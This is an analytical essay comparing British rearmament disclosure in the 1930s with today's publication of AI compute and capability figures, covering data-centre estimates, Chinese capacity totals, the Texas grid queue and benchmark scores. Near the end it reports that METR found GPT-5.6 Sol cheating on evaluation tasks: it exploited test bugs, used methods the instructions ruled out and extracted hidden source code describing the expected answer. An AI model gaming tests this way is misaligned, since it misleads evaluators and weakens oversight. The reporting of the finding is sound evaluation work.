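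Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, called the proposal unprecedented in peacetime and said the House couldn't discuss it without the supporting facts. Five days later the government published a White Paper saying it would be "imprudent to contemplate" spending much less than £1,500 million on defence in the next five years, according to The Spectator's *£1,500,000,000 OR* (1937). This figure was closer to a minimum, unlike the later ceilings on British and French nuclear warheads.

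Chamberlain told the Commons that the government had thought Attlee's request reasonable, and that this was the first public attempt to estimate total defence spending (Hansard's *Defence Loans*). He said it would average £300 million a year, with £80 million coming from the loan and £220 million from revenue. Defence estimates for the current year were £188 million, so taxes or growth would have to yield another £32 million a year with the loan, or £112 million without it.

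The £1,500 million included ordinary spending. Five years at the 1935–36 rate of about £137 million a year would have cost about £690 million, so the programme added about £800 million. That is roughly twice what officials privately estimated in 1935, though their estimate covered a slightly earlier period and a smaller programme.

The government also disclosed a fair amount about what the build-up consisted of. It planned to order three battleships at £8 million each and seven cruisers in the next financial year, and the air force had grown from 31,000 people in 1934 to more than 50,000 in 1936, according to Papers Past's *Arming in the Cause of Peace*. Chamberlain held back details that he thought "dangerous to make public", because he could not share them with members of Parliament alone. He also refused to say whether the programme assumed that Britain would have allies. This may have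 been a more valuable secret than any detail about equipment, because a potential enemy would badly want to know which countries Britain expected to have as allies.

The public explanation for the £1,500 million figure is that Parliament demanded one. George Peden's *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979) describes how the Treasury tried to hold the three services to about that total, so a figure that sounded like a minimum in public worked more like a limit inside the government. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, reviewed the programmes on that basis. In the Cabinet paper *Further Report by the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence*, early in 1938, he explained that the departments had needed to submit new forecasts of their costs. The record does not establish that Chamberlain published the total in order to restrain the services, though that result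 would have suited a Chancellor who wanted to do so.

### What Berlin made of the figure

The best-known evidence that the disclosure worked is a newspaper report of 14 February, two days before the total appeared. The *Observer*'s Berlin correspondent wrote that the £400 million loan had "deeply impressed" the German government and convinced it that Britain was determined to rearm. He added that German newspapers were pretending to be astonished at the cost to persuade their readers to make sacrifices. This was easy because nobody had told the German public what its own armaments cost (Papers Past's *In Imminent Danger*).

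When Britain published the £1,500 million figure, a German government spokesman called it "colossal". He did not deny Britain's right to arm as it saw fit, and he claimed the same right for Germany. His response is decent evidence that Berlin noticed the figures and believed them. The correspondent's claim about what German leaders felt is weaker, because his sources are unknown and officials who wanted to look unthreatening had a reason to sound respectful.

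The British figure impressed Germany but did not make it slow down. In June 1937 the American military attaché in Berlin reported that the country's entire economic life was being organised for war (Overy, *An Economy Geared to War*). German leaders had decided on this before Chamberlain spoke, so the report can't show that the British figure made them speed up.

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the armed services. According to notes by his adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler said that Germany must take new territory by force by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would by then have reduced its relative strength. He also said that Britain had almost certainly written off Czechoslovakia already. Historians disagree about whether he was setting out a plan or arguing for faster rearmament, and the £1,500 million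 does not appear in Hossbach's notes. But the reasoning fits a leader who believed Britain was growing stronger and doubted it would fight. Adam Tooze likewise argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler risked war in 1939 partly because he expected the arms race to turn against Germany.

In the week of the announcement, The Spectator thought the British programme might well speed up the arms race, but hoped the figure would show Germany, Italy and Japan that Britain had resources no other state in Europe could command. British strategists saw economic strength as a "fourth arm of defence", in which they kept a decisive lead (Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*). Its value lay in a long war, so a German leader who expected to win quickly had less reason to fear it. The five-year schedule of British spending also gave him a rough idea of how much time he had.

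### Bonds, shares and the fear of inflation

Chamberlain announced the loan just after official dealings had closed on the Stock Exchange. According to The Spectator (1937), traders assumed that he was about to borrow, so they cut the prices of government bonds, though hardly any trading took place. Prices recovered briefly when people realised that no issue was imminent, then fell again after the weekend. Chamberlain had added to the confusion by saying he could not possibly answer when a member asked whether the government would soon issue stock.

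Shares in arms companies, by contrast, rose. Papers Past's *British Defence Debate* reprints a calculation by the *Daily Herald*, a Labour newspaper, of the gain for 19 shipbuilding, aircraft, armament and steel firms. The last column of the table compares each movement with the programme.

| | Movement | Size relative to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3½% War Loan, 12 January to 16 February | From about 105 to about 102 | About 0.1 percentage points on the yield, or £0.4 million a year on £400 million of new debt |
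| Shares of 19 firms, 10 to 18 February | Up £4.64 million, or 5.6% | 0.3% of £1,500 million |

Both movements were small beside the sums involved, and the announcement does not explain all of the fall in bonds. Bond prices had been slipping since the middle of January, and many investors thought they had peaked in 1935. The Spectator's financial writer also noted that the market had long expected a large defence loan. He thought the statement hurt the market mainly by making investors realise how serious the political and financial situation was. If so, secrecy could only have postponed the fall. The rise in shares does not prove that firms overcharged, since more orders make a firm worth more even if it charges fair prices.

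Labour was worried about a general rise in prices, not just in what the government paid for weapons. The parties had swapped positions on public finance. The Spectator's *The Week in Parliament* (1937) joked that Labour had become the apostles of prudent finance, while the Chancellor had the temporary support of John Maynard Keynes, the economist best known for defending government borrowing in a slump.

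Keynes had told the annual meeting of an insurance company he chaired that the loan was well within the country's capacity and that the government need not pay more than 3%. He pointed to savings banks, building society repayments, public sinking funds and company reserves, which together should produce over £400 million in a single year (Papers Past's *Defence Bill Is Not War Measure*). The government wanted to borrow an average of £80 million a year, about a fifth of that. Chamberlain cited him to the Commons the same day. In *The Times* that March, Keynes was more guarded, writing that the loan need not be inflationary but might come close to the limit without careful planning.

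Prices are only a weak test of who was right, because British wholesale prices fell in 1938 when a recession had left workers and factories idle. Two years after his first speech, Keynes was again urging the Treasury to keep interest low. In The Spectator's *Mr. Keynes on Treasury Borrowing*, he pointed out that £60 million a year in interest pays for a debt of £2,000 million at 3% but only £1,500 million at 4%. The extra point would have cut what the government could borrow by a quarter, whereas a tenth of a point had hardly mattered in February 1937.

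### Profits, aircraft and old figures

On 7 April 1937 Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member of Parliament, asked Inskip how much profit the government allowed its arms contractors. Inskip replied that it had no fixed maximum and settled the profit separately for each job. Mander then asked for the highest profit on any one job. Inskip refused, because every contractor would then want the same, even where it would be "wholly excessive" (Hansard (1937)).

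Suppose, using invented numbers, that contractors' profits ranged from 5% to 15% of cost and averaged 10%. If naming the highest rate led them all to get 15%, the government would pay 115 instead of 110 for work that cost 100, a rise of about 4.5%. That is far more than the disclosure of the £1,500 million seems to have cost. Inskip's answer was less satisfactory for Parliament. When Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour member, asked what would happen if profits proved excessive, Inskip called the question hypothetical. Shinwell replied that every question had to be hypothetical until Inskip revealed the facts. An auditor with access to the contracts could have helped without giving suppliers a profit rate to aim for.

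By March 1938 the government was keeping aircraft numbers secret, though it still discussed the cost of defence with Parliament in its fourth annual White Paper. A Labour member, John Parker, pointed out that a German aviation handbook gave detailed numbers of British first-line and reserve aircraft for March 1937. He asked why Germans could have figures that the House of Commons could not. The minister, Earl Winterton, replied only that Parker would be wrong to assume the figures were accurate (Hansard (1938)). Winterton had himself campaigned for figures in 1935, before he joined the government.

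Winterton could have given that answer whether the handbook was right or wrong, so Germany learned nothing from the answer. The true position was poor, which may well have been a reason for the ministers' secrecy, though nobody in the exchange mentioned it. According to Weapons and Warfare, only 100 Hurricanes and six Spitfires had reached the fighter squadrons by the Czechoslovak crisis that September, and less than half of the mobilised bomber force was ready for combat. In May ministers had published their target for 1940, so foreign governments could see what force Britain planned to have but not its current strength.

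By the time Wood refused to publish old figures in July 1939, Britain was concealing a rate of expansion that a rival might fear. Overy's *The Air War* (1980) gives British production as about 2,800 aircraft in 1938 and 7,900 in 1939, and German production as about 5,200 and 8,300. Because British output was accelerating, publishing figures after the delay that Vyvyan Adams proposed could have made the air force look weaker than it was.

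### The decisions against the four questions

The questions are whether the rival would believe a figure, how much military value publishing it would destroy, how the rival would respond, and what would happen to costs. The answers for 1938 and 1939 are guesses, because they concern figures that ministers never released.

| Decision | Belief | Military loss | German response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
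| March 1935: explain rearmament | High | Negligible | Protest; talks delayed | Probably small |
| May 1935: publish an air target | Moderate | Small | None clearly due to it | Notice of orders for manufacturers |
| March 1936: withhold the total | Outsiders could guess it | Negligible if published | Probably little either way | Lenders surprised later |
| February 1937: publish £1,500 million | High | Small | Impressed, but kept arming | About 0.1 points on bond yields |
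| April 1937: withhold the highest profit | Contractors would have believed it | None | None | Publication would have raised prices |
| March 1938: withhold aircraft numbers | High, since they were unflattering | Moderate | Might have become bolder | Little |
| July 1939: withhold delayed figures | Moderate | Small | Caution or haste | Little |

Inskip had the strongest case for secrecy, because the harm he described would have followed almost automatically and did not depend on Germany. Withholding the total in 1936 was harder to justify, because it protected no weapon and publishing a rough range would have prepared lenders and members of Parliament for the following year.

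Publishing the £1,500 million figure was sensible even though it did not deter Hitler. Parliament had to approve the loan, manufacturers gained five years' notice of demand, and lenders asked for only slightly higher returns. The air target of 1935 was less useful. Britain set it in response to an inflated German claim but was slow to meet it, and the figures Sassoon gave in December revealed the delay.

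In 1938 ministers had a good military reason to hide the air force's weakness, but secrecy also spared them criticism for it. By 1939 Wood no longer had that military reason. Current production figures might have made Germany more cautious, or they might have persuaded Hitler to fight before Britain grew stronger. He already believed that time was against him, so publishing them in the last weeks of peace would have been a gamble. Britain would have done better to show several months earlier that its production was rising, when Germany had longer to reconsider.

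## Publishing how much AI compute exists or is planned

British ministers could state their air force's strength in first-line aircraft, although people argued about which aircraft to count. Compute has no single natural unit, so the same build-up can look large when measured in chips but small in operations per second.

### Chips, megawatts and operations

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little, so analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI computing exists and who has it, defines the unit in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, a widely used processor from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI puts that peak at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the short numerical format that, as far as it knows, most frontier training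 runs use.

The table compares two data centres. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, holds chips belonging to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Horinger is a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The estimates come from three Epoch pages, *Colossus 2*, *Huawei Horinger* and *AI data centers updates*.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 440,000 | about 112,000 | 26% |
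| Power for computing hardware | 946 MW | 170 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | 7% |

A rival who saw only the chip counts would think Horinger was a quarter the size of Colossus 2. Megawatts are a better guide, but a megawatt still supports about two and a half times as much computing at Colossus 2 as at Horinger.

Measuring in megawatts also understates growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more with the same power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year).

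The number of operations chips can perform is the closest measure of what a training run needs. But a chip reaches its peak speed only if its memory can supply data fast enough and its software works well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

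None of these units shows what the compute is used for. Chips may be running existing models for customers rather than training new ones, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Training compute is also only an input, so even a correct figure for it doesn't directly measure what the resulting model can do.

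### From 946 megawatts to a training run

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest data centre that Epoch tracked, at 946 MW. This is its IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling. If P is the IT power, w the IT power per chip, f the peak operations per second of one chip, T the length of the run in seconds and u the share of the peak that the run achieves, the number of operations is

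C = (P / w) × f × T × u.

1. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, described the site's first cluster in an S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. It had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", or 1.91 kW per processor. Epoch takes this to mean power for the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes w about 2.18 kW.
2. Dividing 946 MW by 2.18 kW gives about 435,000 processors.
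3. Epoch's figures for the first cluster imply about 2.5 H100-equivalents per processor, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The whole site can therefore do about 2.2 × 10²¹ a second.
4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the site could do at most 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations in that time.
5. Real runs fall well short of the peak. If this one achieves 40%, it performs about 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

The 40% efficiency figure is an assumption. At 30% the answer would be 5.6 × 10²⁷, and at 50%, 9.4 × 10²⁷. The calculation also assumes that all the processors are equally fast and that the whole site trains one model without a break. Epoch lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as the three users of Colossus 2. If one of them trained a model on a third of the site, the answer would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁷, so uncertainty about how the users share the site matters more here than uncertainty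 about efficiency.

The 946 MW is not an independent measurement either. The filing gives 210, 220 and "over 400" MW for successive groups of processors. These add up to 830 MW, and adding Epoch's 14% gives 946 MW, so the conversion partly reverses Epoch's own calculation. Aerial images provide the independent check. In them, Epoch found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generating equipment for about 900 MW.

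### What companies and governments publish

China's government publishes a national total for AI computing, which it calls "intelligent computing capacity". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put it at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. By the end of September the total was 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

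The ministry also publishes a plan. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and that the plan includes some sites with 100,000 or more. If the target refers to the end of 2030, capacity needs to grow by only about 37% a year from September 2026. Either the planners chose a number they were confident of passing, or they expect chips to become harder to get.

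China's total for June probably cannot be compared directly with the peak of Colossus 2, because the announcement as reported does not give the numerical format. The total was nominally slightly less than the peak of Colossus 2 alone, about 2,200 EFLOPS. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, notes that an earlier Chinese goal of 300 EFLOPS was for 32-bit numbers, while Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 is for 8-bit ones. A chip typically does about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The June total was therefore worth about 2.2 million H100s if it was in 16-bit numbers, but only 1.1 million if it was in 8-bit numbers.

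Some of this capacity may also be idle. The ministry put the utilisation of all computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). But the Russian report *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, from ServerNews, describes idle data centres under a national programme to move computing to western China, where land and power are cheaper.

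The American government does not seem to publish a comparable total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, estimated that data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but that figure covers all data centres, not just those used for AI.

Most American figures come from companies, and often become public because investors want them. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Spending plans also indicate capacity, much as Sir Kingsley Wood's £2 million a week did. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a plan to spend $100 billion on new sites implies roughly 2.6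 GW.

Developers are more secretive about the compute behind a particular model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* describes the wider practice. Developers have a good commercial reason for withholding these figures, because a rival who knows how well a model performs and how much compute it took can judge how efficient the developer's methods are. Publishing training compute therefore reveals something about those methods as well as the amount of compute used.

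A developer can instead tell a regulator in confidence. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used or will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. They must also keep a record of the training compute and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. Running at 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would pass the threshold in a little over three hours, so for a frontier model the record is much more informative than the notification.

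Most data-centre projects in Texas answered a confidential survey, but few developers have agreed to make details public. In 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent projects a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% replied. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish the projects' energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By early December only six had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

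The state also won't name the projects that keep their answers private. This removes much of the pressure to publish, because the unravelling argument applies only if the public can easily tell which projects are withholding answers.

### How outsiders estimate a data centre

Outsiders can often check a company's claims because a large data centre produces a lot of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images of newly cleared land, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A statistical model uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and the researchers convert this into IT power. They then infer the type of chip from what the owner has probably bought. A separate *Methodology* (2026) on chip ownership relies on Nvidia's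 disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

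Epoch thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site (1,037 MW) ahead of Colossus 2 (946 MW), but the gap of about 10% is well within that margin.

Permits help because data centers' backup generators usually run on diesel, so operators need air pollution permits that list the generators. But permits describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between official accounts and images of two sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates. It warns against relying on companies' timelines or permits alone.

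Researchers estimating China's AI compute have fewer documents to work from. Epoch judged that one building at Horinger was operating, based partly on cars parked outside and on the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite photographs. In November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for the site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its projection from 168,000 to 141,000.

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Even a perfect image doesn't show which company is renting the chips inside.

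Finding one large data centre is much easier than showing that a country has no others. American analysts had the same problem with Soviet missiles. A government that wanted to hide its compute could spread it over many small sites, though this would make a single large training run harder.

A company loses little by publishing the size of a large finished site, because rivals can estimate it anyway and the chips work just as well when their number is known. A precise address could help a saboteur. ERCOT thought that worry about exact locations partly explained the poor response in Texas, and offered to ask for the county instead. But withholding an address does little to protect a site that is already on a public satellite map.

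### The Texas queue

Planned sites are much harder to check than finished ones. By August 2026 developers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 1,800 projects totalling about 474 GW of demand. About 90% were data centres. The grid's record demand was 91 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

The cost alone shows that developers won't build most of the data centres in the queue. Epoch's typical figure is $30 billion per gigawatt, counting the power used for cooling and other overheads. If data centres account for about 427 GW of the queue and are all for AI, they would cost almost $13 trillion. Epoch puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

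KSAT's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that both ERCOT and developers' representatives say many projects are unlikely to happen because they lack financing or a tenant. A developer can also request connections in several places for one data centre. A 2025 state law requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. It also requires financial commitments and control of a site before ERCOT will study a project. These conditions make requests costly and therefore more informative, as in Fearon's bargaining model.

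ERCOT's first attempt to sort the projects supports the doubts. In September it conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and 158 totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier. It left 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, out of the first group it would study, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier is about a seventh of the 474 GW. The sorting doesn't predict which projects will be built, since an excluded project could still go ahead later and a top-tier project could still fail. ERCOT's full audit was due on 10 December.

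A foreign analyst who took the queue as a build-up in progress could overestimate American plans several times over. This could happen even if nobody in Texas was bluffing, since each developer may just have wanted to keep its options open. The queue misled people at home too. KSAT reports that its size kept ERCOT from issuing demand forecasts, which power companies would need when deciding what to build.

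### Stargate and Huawei's roadmap

Unlike a bomber force, a published compute lead threatens no punishment, so it can discourage rivals only by persuading them that competing is hopeless or not worth the money.

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years. Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, replied publicly that they didn't have the money. By the end of February contractors were clearing land for his company's Colossus 2 data centre. He may have decided to build it before the announcement, but Stargate evidently did not deter him.

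The reaction from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, was similar. On 24 February it said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $52 billion, in computing and AI over three years. A month later its chairman, Joe Tsai, said he was astounded by the sums under discussion in the United States, including $500 billion, and did not think they were entirely necessary. He also saw the beginnings of a bubble. Tsai's remarks suggest why a huge figure may not discourage a competitor, who can believe it and still think the money wasted. Stargate did not necessarily cause Alibaba's investment, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model in January, which gave Alibaba another reason to spend.

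A low compute figure can alarm a rival more than a high one if it implies better methods. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, an unusually small number, for the main training run of an earlier model. In late January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

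In September 2025, after years of saying little about its AI chips, Huawei published a roadmap for them with launch dates up to 2028. The month before, a Huawei executive had claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome American restrictions on computing, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That claim needed checking because Huawei had customers to win at home.

Epoch AI has done some of that checking. It expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and will do nine times as much computing with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable memory and did nearly three times as much computing with each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's.

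Americans drew opposite policy conclusions from Huawei's progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the United States should therefore keep its export controls. It calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales. Officials had reportedly concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance.

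If that report is right, evidence of Chinese strength led the administration to relax its controls, whereas the deterrence model predicts restraint and the spiral model predicts arming. The administration had other reasons too, including a share of the revenue from the sales. Nvidia stood to gain if Huawei looked strong, as the US Air Force once did if the Soviet missile force looked large.

### OpenAI's memory deals

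In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers. OpenAI might take up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, about 40% of world capacity, according to *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale*, from the French technology site Clubic. The agreements were letters of intent, not firm orders. Within weeks the price of a common memory kit at one French retailer rose from €139 to more than €340.

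Clubic blames the announcement for much of the disruption, but prices had started to rise before it. In *AI boom drives record 172% surge in DRAM prices*, Sims cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that contract prices for DRAM in the third quarter of 2025 were 171.8% higher than a year earlier. Retail prices for the older DDR4 type began to climb between July and September, and prices for DDR5, the type in the French kit, followed in October. This timing is consistent with the deals affecting prices, but manufacturers were also switching production between the two types during an AI boom.

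Later price increases had separate causes. Contract prices rose by a further 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026. According to TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), cloud companies were buying more ordinary servers to run AI models while suppliers had very little stock. When those companies accepted higher prices, other customers did the same to secure supply. Maruccia, in *Samsung and SK Hynix are jacking up DRAM prices*, also cites heavy orders for the special memory used in AI chips.

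In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high, though a shift towards more expensive products could explain part of the increase. Because output grew so little, heavy buying alone could have caused much of the rise.

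OpenAI's announcement probably led some customers to buy earlier, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of the shortage. A better test would compare daily prices just before and after the announcement for types of memory OpenAI wanted and types it didn't. If no chips had changed hands, as Clubic reports, any early effect must have come from the news itself.

Clubic also reports that neither supplier knew the other was signing a similar agreement. If so, OpenAI kept its total demand secret during the negotiations, when secrecy helps a buyer most.

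Buyers have since moved to longer contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that by October 2026 memory makers had committed up to 70% of their capacity under deals that typically last three to five years. These contracts give the makers a reason to build factories, as long orders do for makers of artillery shells. Until those factories open, buyers without contracts have to compete for the remaining capacity.

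### Land purchases and local secrecy

Data centre developers often buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2018, a Google subsidiary called Sharka LLC negotiated tax relief for a data centre in Midlothian, Texas, while residents did not know that Google was behind it. Such secrecy can keep land prices down, as it did for Disney in Florida.

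Secrecy might save a developer money on land, but the saving is small compared with the cost of the data centre. If a one-gigawatt site needs 1,000 acres at $50,000 an acre, the land costs $50 million. If publicity doubled that price, the developer would pay another $50 million, about 0.13% of Epoch's $38 billion figure for the data centre. Secrecy may matter more for keeping a rival from buying the site first or for delaying local opposition.

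It can also make that opposition worse. When Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas audit in August 2026, he wrote that some data centres had made it necessary by failing to comply with an earlier state survey of their water and power use. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, six times the extra cost of the land in the example. Abbott was also worried about grid reliability and might have ordered an audit anyway.

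## Publishing what frontier AI systems can do

Developers publish four main kinds of capability figures, which describe the results of AI development rather than the compute used. The examples in the table are models from OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Kind of figure | Example from 2026 | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Claude Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 tests | Learn that a result is possible |
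| Length of task completed | 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, under one scoring rule | Estimate the pace of progress |
| Danger threshold crossed | GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | Prepare defences, or seek the same ability |
| AI's share of AI research | Claude led 26% of it at Anthropic | Guess how soon better models will follow |

Test scores and task lengths are most like a count of ships, because a model works just as well after rivals learn them. Declaring that a model can hack is closer to revealing a clandestine capability, because hacking depends on unrepaired flaws and the announcement gives software owners a reason to look for them. On Green and Long's conditions, the ability is safer to reveal if the model can find new flaws faster than owners repair the old ones. The share of research done by AI is more like the speed of a shipyard. Publishing the percentage reveals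 little, but explaining what makes the research faster would show rivals a mechanism they could copy.

A published score can help a rival even if it doesn't reveal the method behind it. Suppose a research programme costs 10 and is worth 25 if it succeeds. A rival that puts the chance of success at 30% doesn't start, because the expected value is 7.5, less than the cost. If a competitor's score then raises the rival's estimate to 80%, the expected value rises to 20 and the programme is worth trying, even though the rival knows no more about how to do it.

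### What test scores and task lengths measure

Test scores soon stop being informative. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI systems take only months to master tests that the test designers expected to stay hard for years. In one test, a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The test could then no longer separate a good model from a much better one.

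Ratings based on human votes have no top score, but they can make models look very similar. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models' ratings on the Arena Leaderboard, which uses such votes, were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,481 for OpenAI and 1,424 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. These use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of D points gives a chance of winning of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Anthropic's model would therefore win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's and 61% against DeepSeek's. Voters compare two answers and don't test whether a model can do research or break into a computer, so a government might mistake close ratings for near parity in what the models can do.

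METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task that a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a simple version of the curve, a model with horizon h has a chance h / (h + t) of completing a task of length t. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then have an 80% chance of completing a 2.8-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 45-hour one, so it could not reliably complete 11-hour tasks.

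The method depends on having enough long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. It could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

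| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under the usual scoring rule, which does not count cheating as success. Counting it as success made the model's time horizon about 24 times as long. If horizons double roughly every four months, as Anthropic estimates, the choice of rule makes a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. By comparison, the British Admiralty's forecast of German dreadnoughts for 1912 was only 70% too high, and everyone agreed on what counted as a dreadnought.

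How to count cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants honest work should count it as failure. A government worried about models escaping their controls might count some of it as success, since finding hidden source code takes skill. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

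### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic announced on 17 September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the scale behind this figure, which ranges from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. "Leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

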